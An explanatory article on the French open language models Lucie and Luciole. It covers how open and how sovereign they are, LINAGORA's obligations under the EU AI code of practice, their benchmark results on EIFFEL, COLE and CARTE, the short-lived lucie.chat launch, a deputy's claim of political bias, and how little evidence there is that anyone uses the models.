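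Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1 is not fully open. OpenLLM-France released its weights and training recipe in July 2026 but promised the post-training data for later. This makes it less open than the model it was built from, even though it is the version most people are likely to try, since they want a model that answers questions.

### How sovereign are the models?

The models also depend heavily on American suppliers. The text in regional languages comes from FineWeb 2, a dataset by Hugging Face, an American company with French founders. Luciole-8B uses an adapted Nvidia design and was trained with Nvidia software and chips. OpenLLM-France thanks three Nvidia employees for their help.

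Some of these dependencies are more serious than others. Once a French team has downloaded a dataset or program under an open licence, its maker can't easily take it back, but can stop maintaining it. Nvidia has already moved the software used to train Luciole into other packages, so anyone repeating the training must keep the old version working or adapt the code. The dependence on chips is much more serious, because a supplier or government can refuse to sell the next ones.

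Another, less obvious dependence can come from how developers choose web pages. Hunter notes that they often use a classifier, a program trained on a language model's ratings of page quality. If that language model learned mostly from English, the classifier may select French pages by American standards, even for a dataset that is 30% French.

Luciole can fairly be called "sovereign" in the sense that a French school or ministry can run, inspect and change it without asking anyone's permission. That does not mean France could have built it without American technology.

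### The EU code of practice

LINAGORA has also signed the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as have far larger companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The voluntary code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code, which should reduce their paperwork.

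Only part of it matters much for Lucie and Luciole. The safety chapter doesn't apply to them because it covers only the most advanced models. The transparency chapter, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to document their models, keep old versions of the documentation for ten years and normally answer questions from companies building on the models within 14 days. It exempts free and open source models that meet the AI Act's conditions, and LINAGORA publishes much of this information anyway.

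The copyright chapter has no such general exemption. As reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it commits LINAGORA to:

- keep a written copyright policy and put someone in charge of it;
- make its web crawlers obey robots.txt, respect paywalls and avoid known piracy sites;
- take reasonable technical steps to stop its models from reproducing protected text unlawfully;
- give copyright owners a contact point and deal with their complaints.

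The developer of an open source model must also warn users in the documentation against infringing uses, but doesn't have to restrict use in the licence. This matters to OpenLLM-France, whose second condition rules out such restrictions.

The crawler rules apply only when a signatory crawls the web itself or has someone do so on its behalf, while LINAGORA has relied heavily on collections others had already made. EU copyright law still applies to that text, as the chapter points out, but the code doesn't specify what to do about an article that a crawler copied before its publisher opted out. Developers may also have to respect more opt-out signals in future. In December 2025, the technology-law publisher SCL (2025) reported that the European Commission was consulting on which machine-readable signals they should respect besides robots.txt. An old crawl may not include newer signals, so LINAGORA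 would have to check the websites again.

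## How well the models perform and how they were received

On standard French tests, Lucie-7B comes close to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model from 2024. It does worse in English, and it is bad at arithmetic.

*EIFFEL* (Noel, Asher and colleagues, 2026) compares the two base models on three multiple-choice tests, in English and in French translation. ARC Challenge has school science questions, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag has short passages for which the model picks the most sensible ending. Guessing gives about 25% on each. In French, Lucie scored 44% on ARC Challenge, 36% on MMLU and 65% on HellaSwag, against 47%, 39% and 65% for Llama. In English, Lucie was seven or eight points behind Llama on every test. These results are respectable, given that Meta trained Llama on nearly five times as much text.

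This result doesn't show that the extra French in Lucie's training text helped, though. EuroLLM 9B, a European model whose training text was only 5 to 6% French, beat Lucie by two points on all three French tests. Noel and colleagues suspect that translated tests favour models trained mostly on English. Translated questions can still be about American subjects, such as the questions on American law in MMLU.

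In early 2025, Gouvert and colleagues tested Lucie on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The base model solved 8.4% of them after the main phase of pretraining and 6.7% after the phase that prepared it for long documents. A short final phase of training on high-quality text raised the score to 23.5%.

### Two days of lucie.chat

On 23 January 2025, LINAGORA opened a chatbot based on Lucie to the public at lucie.chat. It took the site down two days later, after users had posted many of the chatbot's mistakes on social media. Lucie had described cow's eggs as a healthy food and given 5 × (3 + 2) as 17.

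News organisations in France and abroad covered the story. It was especially awkward because the state had helped pay for the project and the education ministry planned to use a version of Lucie in schools. LINAGORA explained that Lucie was a research model with very little instruction training, and said it had released the chatbot too early.

The technical part of this explanation is convincing. If a user asks a base model about the benefits of cow's eggs, the most likely continuation is a paragraph about their benefits, because people who write about a food's benefits are usually describing a real food. Developers correct this by training the model on examples where the right response points out the mistake, and then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Gouvert and colleagues offered Lucie's instruct versions only as demonstrations and had done no preference training.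 The wrong sum is also unsurprising from a model that scored 23.5% on grade-school problems.

None of this explains why LINAGORA released the model as a public chatbot. Most people had used ChatGPT by then and would expect something similar. Visitors to a chatbot type a question without first reading the warnings available to researchers who download an experimental model.

### The charge of political bias

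Alexandre Sabatou, a National Assembly deputy from the far-right National Rally, also raised the affair in *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, a written question to the education minister published on 4 February 2025. He conceded that errors like Lucie's were normal for an AI in testing and that the project was doing no worse than its predecessors had at the same stage. But he complained that Lucie had defended communism and its totalitarian regimes, and he blamed the programmers, who he said had written this bias into the code.

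A language model's leanings come from the text it learns from, including the sample answers used in instruction training. The training code only adjusts the weights to predict text better, and it has no place for a programmer to enter a view of communism.

Developers do choose their models' training text, so a more careful charge would be that LINAGORA picked sources or wrote sample answers that favoured the left. This is at least possible, and Lucie is one of the few models that outsiders could check for it, because most of its training data and all its code are public. Sabatou did not point to any document in the data or any line of the code.

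A more mundane explanation is that Lucie's answers followed the assumptions in users' questions. A model that describes cow's eggs as if they existed would probably also repeat a question's assumption that communism was a success. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to ask about several ideologies, with questions worded for and against each, and count the answers. Nobody seems to have done this while the site was open.

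Sabatou had better grounds for complaining that Lucie had no filters for sensitive historical subjects. He asked what the government would do about ideology in research and higher education, and the question passed from the education ministry to the ministry for research. The government does not appear to have published a reply.

### Does more French in training help?

OpenLLM-France was founded on the belief that a model needs a lot of French text to be good at French. Noel and colleagues, three of whom work at LINAGORA, tested this with idioms, which are hard to get right by translating from English.

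Their test, EIFFEL, contains 602 French expressions, each in a sentence with a gap and four possible ways to fill it. In one sentence, the speaker wanted to sign up for a course on AI but missed the chance. The French expression is *rater le coche* ("miss the coach"), while the English one is "miss the boat", so the wrong answers include the boat to catch models that translate from English. Of the expressions, 88 match English word for word, 100 are similar and 414 have no close equivalent. The researchers check which of the four completions the model gives the highest probability, so it doesn't have to write anything.

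Lucie scored 94%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 89%. The gap was much wider among small models. CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on equal amounts of French and English, scored 95%, against 66% for Meta's 1B model. It also beat Meta's 70B model, which scored 92%. When Lucie got an expression that resembles an English one wrong, it almost always picked the literal translation, according to an analysis of an early version of the test.

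These models differ in much more than their share of French, so Noel and colleagues also trained seven models of their own. Each had 1 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, and only the mix of French and English varied between them.

| French share of training text | French idioms (EIFFEL) | HellaSwag in French | HellaSwag in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 26% | 42% |
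| About 1% | 50% | 29% | 43% |
| About 5% | 71% | 32% | 42% |
| 33% | 85% | 37% | 40% |
| 50% | 89% | 38% | 38% |
| 67% | 91% | 38% | 36% |
| 100% | 89% | 38% | 28% |

This is good evidence that a model trained on a few per cent of French misses things that a more balanced one learns. Going from 5% to 33% French raised the score on idioms by 14 points and lowered the score on the English test by only two. Going beyond a third brought little further improvement, which suggests that the mix used for Lucie was sensible.

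Noel and colleagues describe a one-third share of French as a tipping point, but they trained no model between 5% and 33%, so the threshold, if there is one, could just as well be 10% or 20%. They also acknowledge that the amount of French rose with its share. In their experiment, 5% was about 5 billion tokens, but in a run of 4 trillion tokens it would be 200 billion. EuroLLM 9B, trained on 5 to 6% French, scored 93% on the idioms, almost the same as Lucie. A developer with a very large budget may therefore get most of the benefit from a small share of French.

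The team had the budget for only one run per mix, so a two-point difference may be due to chance. The larger models also score so high on EIFFEL that it can hardly distinguish them. LINAGORA has an obvious interest in the result, but it released the test and all seven models so others can check it.

On the culturally sensitive questions of INCLUDE, a test drawn from documents originally in French, Lucie and Llama 3.1 8B both scored 48%. Gaperon 8B, a French-English model from the research institute Inria, scored 54%. Noel and colleagues object that many of these questions aren't very cultural, such as one about slowing down before a tight bend in the mountains. The objection is fair, but their own results then offer little support for the claim about French culture.

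### Knowing French and following instructions

Lucie does far worse on tests where it has to work out what kind of answer is expected. *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025), from Université Laval in Quebec, tested 95 models without worked examples on 23 tasks in French, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, came first with 70.1%. Lucie's base model got 37.8%, and an instruct version trained on answers written by people got 35.4%. Its replacement, Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1, got 29.2%, which is below the 31.2% from picking answers at random.

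Lucie can score below chance and still know French, because a model loses marks for answering in the wrong form, for instance with a sentence where the marking program expects a single label. Other results in COLE look odd for the same reason. Meta's 1B base model beat its 8B one, and a 32B instruct model from the Allen Institute for AI finished below random. Still, an instruct model is meant to follow instructions, and Lucie's v1.1 did worse than the base model it came from, which fits LINAGORA's own account of what went wrong with lucie.chat.

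The contrast is even clearer with idioms. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested whether models could match expressions with their definitions. Lucie's base model scored 10% on expressions from Quebec and 11% on expressions from France, about what guessing among ten definitions would give. Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, scored 83% on both. Lucie can tell which words complete a French expression, as EIFFEL shows, but it can't use that knowledge to answer a question about the expression. Some of this is expected of a base model, but the instruct version did no better in the same test.

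### Luciole and knowledge of France

The best published comparison for Luciole is *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos et al., 2026), a test of knowledge about the regions of France. It is not fully independent, because the OpenLLM France project supported the work and the test was written at the École Polytechnique, whose computer science laboratory belongs to the consortium. However, it includes 32 models with downloadable weights, and not all of the results are favourable to Luciole.

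CARTE has 3,132 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as farming, local history, transport and regional vocabulary. The scores below are averages over three rounds, with zero, one and three solved examples before each question.

| Model | Weights, in billions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luciole-23B-Instruct | 23.2 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 9.0 | 72.8% |
| Luciole-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 70.8% |
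| Mistral Nemo | 12.2 | 70.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 12.2 | 70.4% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9.2 | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 8.0 | 67.7% |
| Gaperon 8B, instruct version | 8.0 | 64.6% |
| Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 | 6.7 | 55.5% |
| Luciole-1B-Instruct | 1.3 | 44.9% |

Luciole-8B is the more impressive of the two larger models, and a success for a small team working with public data. It scores 15 points higher than Lucie, beats Llama at the same size and matches two models that are 50% larger. Among models of roughly its size, only Qwen does better, and only slightly.

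Luciole-23B ranks first among the 32 models, but it is more than twice as large as most of its rivals. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues found that, across all the models, having ten times as many weights was associated with scoring about 28 points higher. By that rough rule, a model of Luciole-23B's size should beat one of Qwen's size by about 12 points, but Luciole-23B leads by only 3. The rule may predict too large a lead, since gains get harder near the top. A comparison with other dense models of 20 to 30 billion weights would settle the question, but CARTE doesn't include any.

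All of these models are well behind those that companies offer over the internet. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.2% of the questions correctly. It had an advantage, because Almeida Carneiro and colleagues used an earlier Gemini model to write the questions from French documents. But GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with no such connection, answered 85.4% correctly.

Some answer keys may also be wrong. Volunteers checked a quarter of the candidate questions by hand and judged 89% of those correct. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, screened the rest. The volunteers later reviewed 190 questions that nearly every model had failed and removed 41. Such errors should affect all the models similarly, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

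The French models had no clear advantage on the 220 questions about regional vocabulary. Without solved examples, Luciole-23B scored 77.3% and Luciole-8B 74.1%, while Mistral Nemo scored 78.6%. Regional languages made up 0.4% of Luciole's training data, which may have been too little to matter, and many of the questions concern local varieties of French rather than separate languages.

On CARTE, the Claire version built on Mistral-7B scored 48.0% without solved examples, well below Mistral-7B's own 59.7%. With three examples, Claire scored 60.1% and Mistral-7B 61.2%. The extra training on French conversation seems to have left most of Mistral's knowledge intact but made Claire worse at recognising an exam question. It added no knowledge of France that this test could detect.

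OpenLLM-France has run its own comparison of Luciole-8B's base model with seven others, including Qwen3 8B and a newer Mistral model, Ministral 3 8B. It publishes the results as graphs on the model's page. The graphs cover eight languages, including French, as well as long documents. The results would be useful to anyone choosing a model, since CARTE does not measure whether Luciole can summarise a report or write a decent letter.

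### Who uses the models?

There is much less evidence of use than of performance. OpenLLM-France's page for Luciole-8B-Base showed 22 downloads in a month, very few for a community with more than 1,100 members on Discord. That count leaves out some users, such as anyone who took a checkpoint from LINAGORA's own server. Downloads of the instruct version would be a better measure of public interest, because a base model mainly interests developers who want to train it further.

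Deployments are hard to find too. In early 2025, Gouvert and colleagues mentioned a plan to deploy Lucie with the French cloud company Exaion, but this doesn't show that customers ever used it. Another company, Featherless, rents out one of the seven EIFFEL models, the one trained only on French. Its page *OpenLLM-France/luciole-ablation-1B-fr1.0* (2026) describes the model as a research tool that is not suited to everyday tasks. In education, where the state's expectations were highest, no results from a trial with pupils or teachers seem to have been published.

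Researchers are the clearest users so far. They could test Lucie and Luciole for COLE and CARTE without asking LINAGORA. Noel and colleagues could relate Lucie's scores to its training mix because they knew what was in it, but they couldn't find the same figures for Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral 3.1. These researchers mostly studied the finished models. Publishing the Lucie and Luciole datasets was supposed to let outside teams train new models on them, but examples of that are harder to find.
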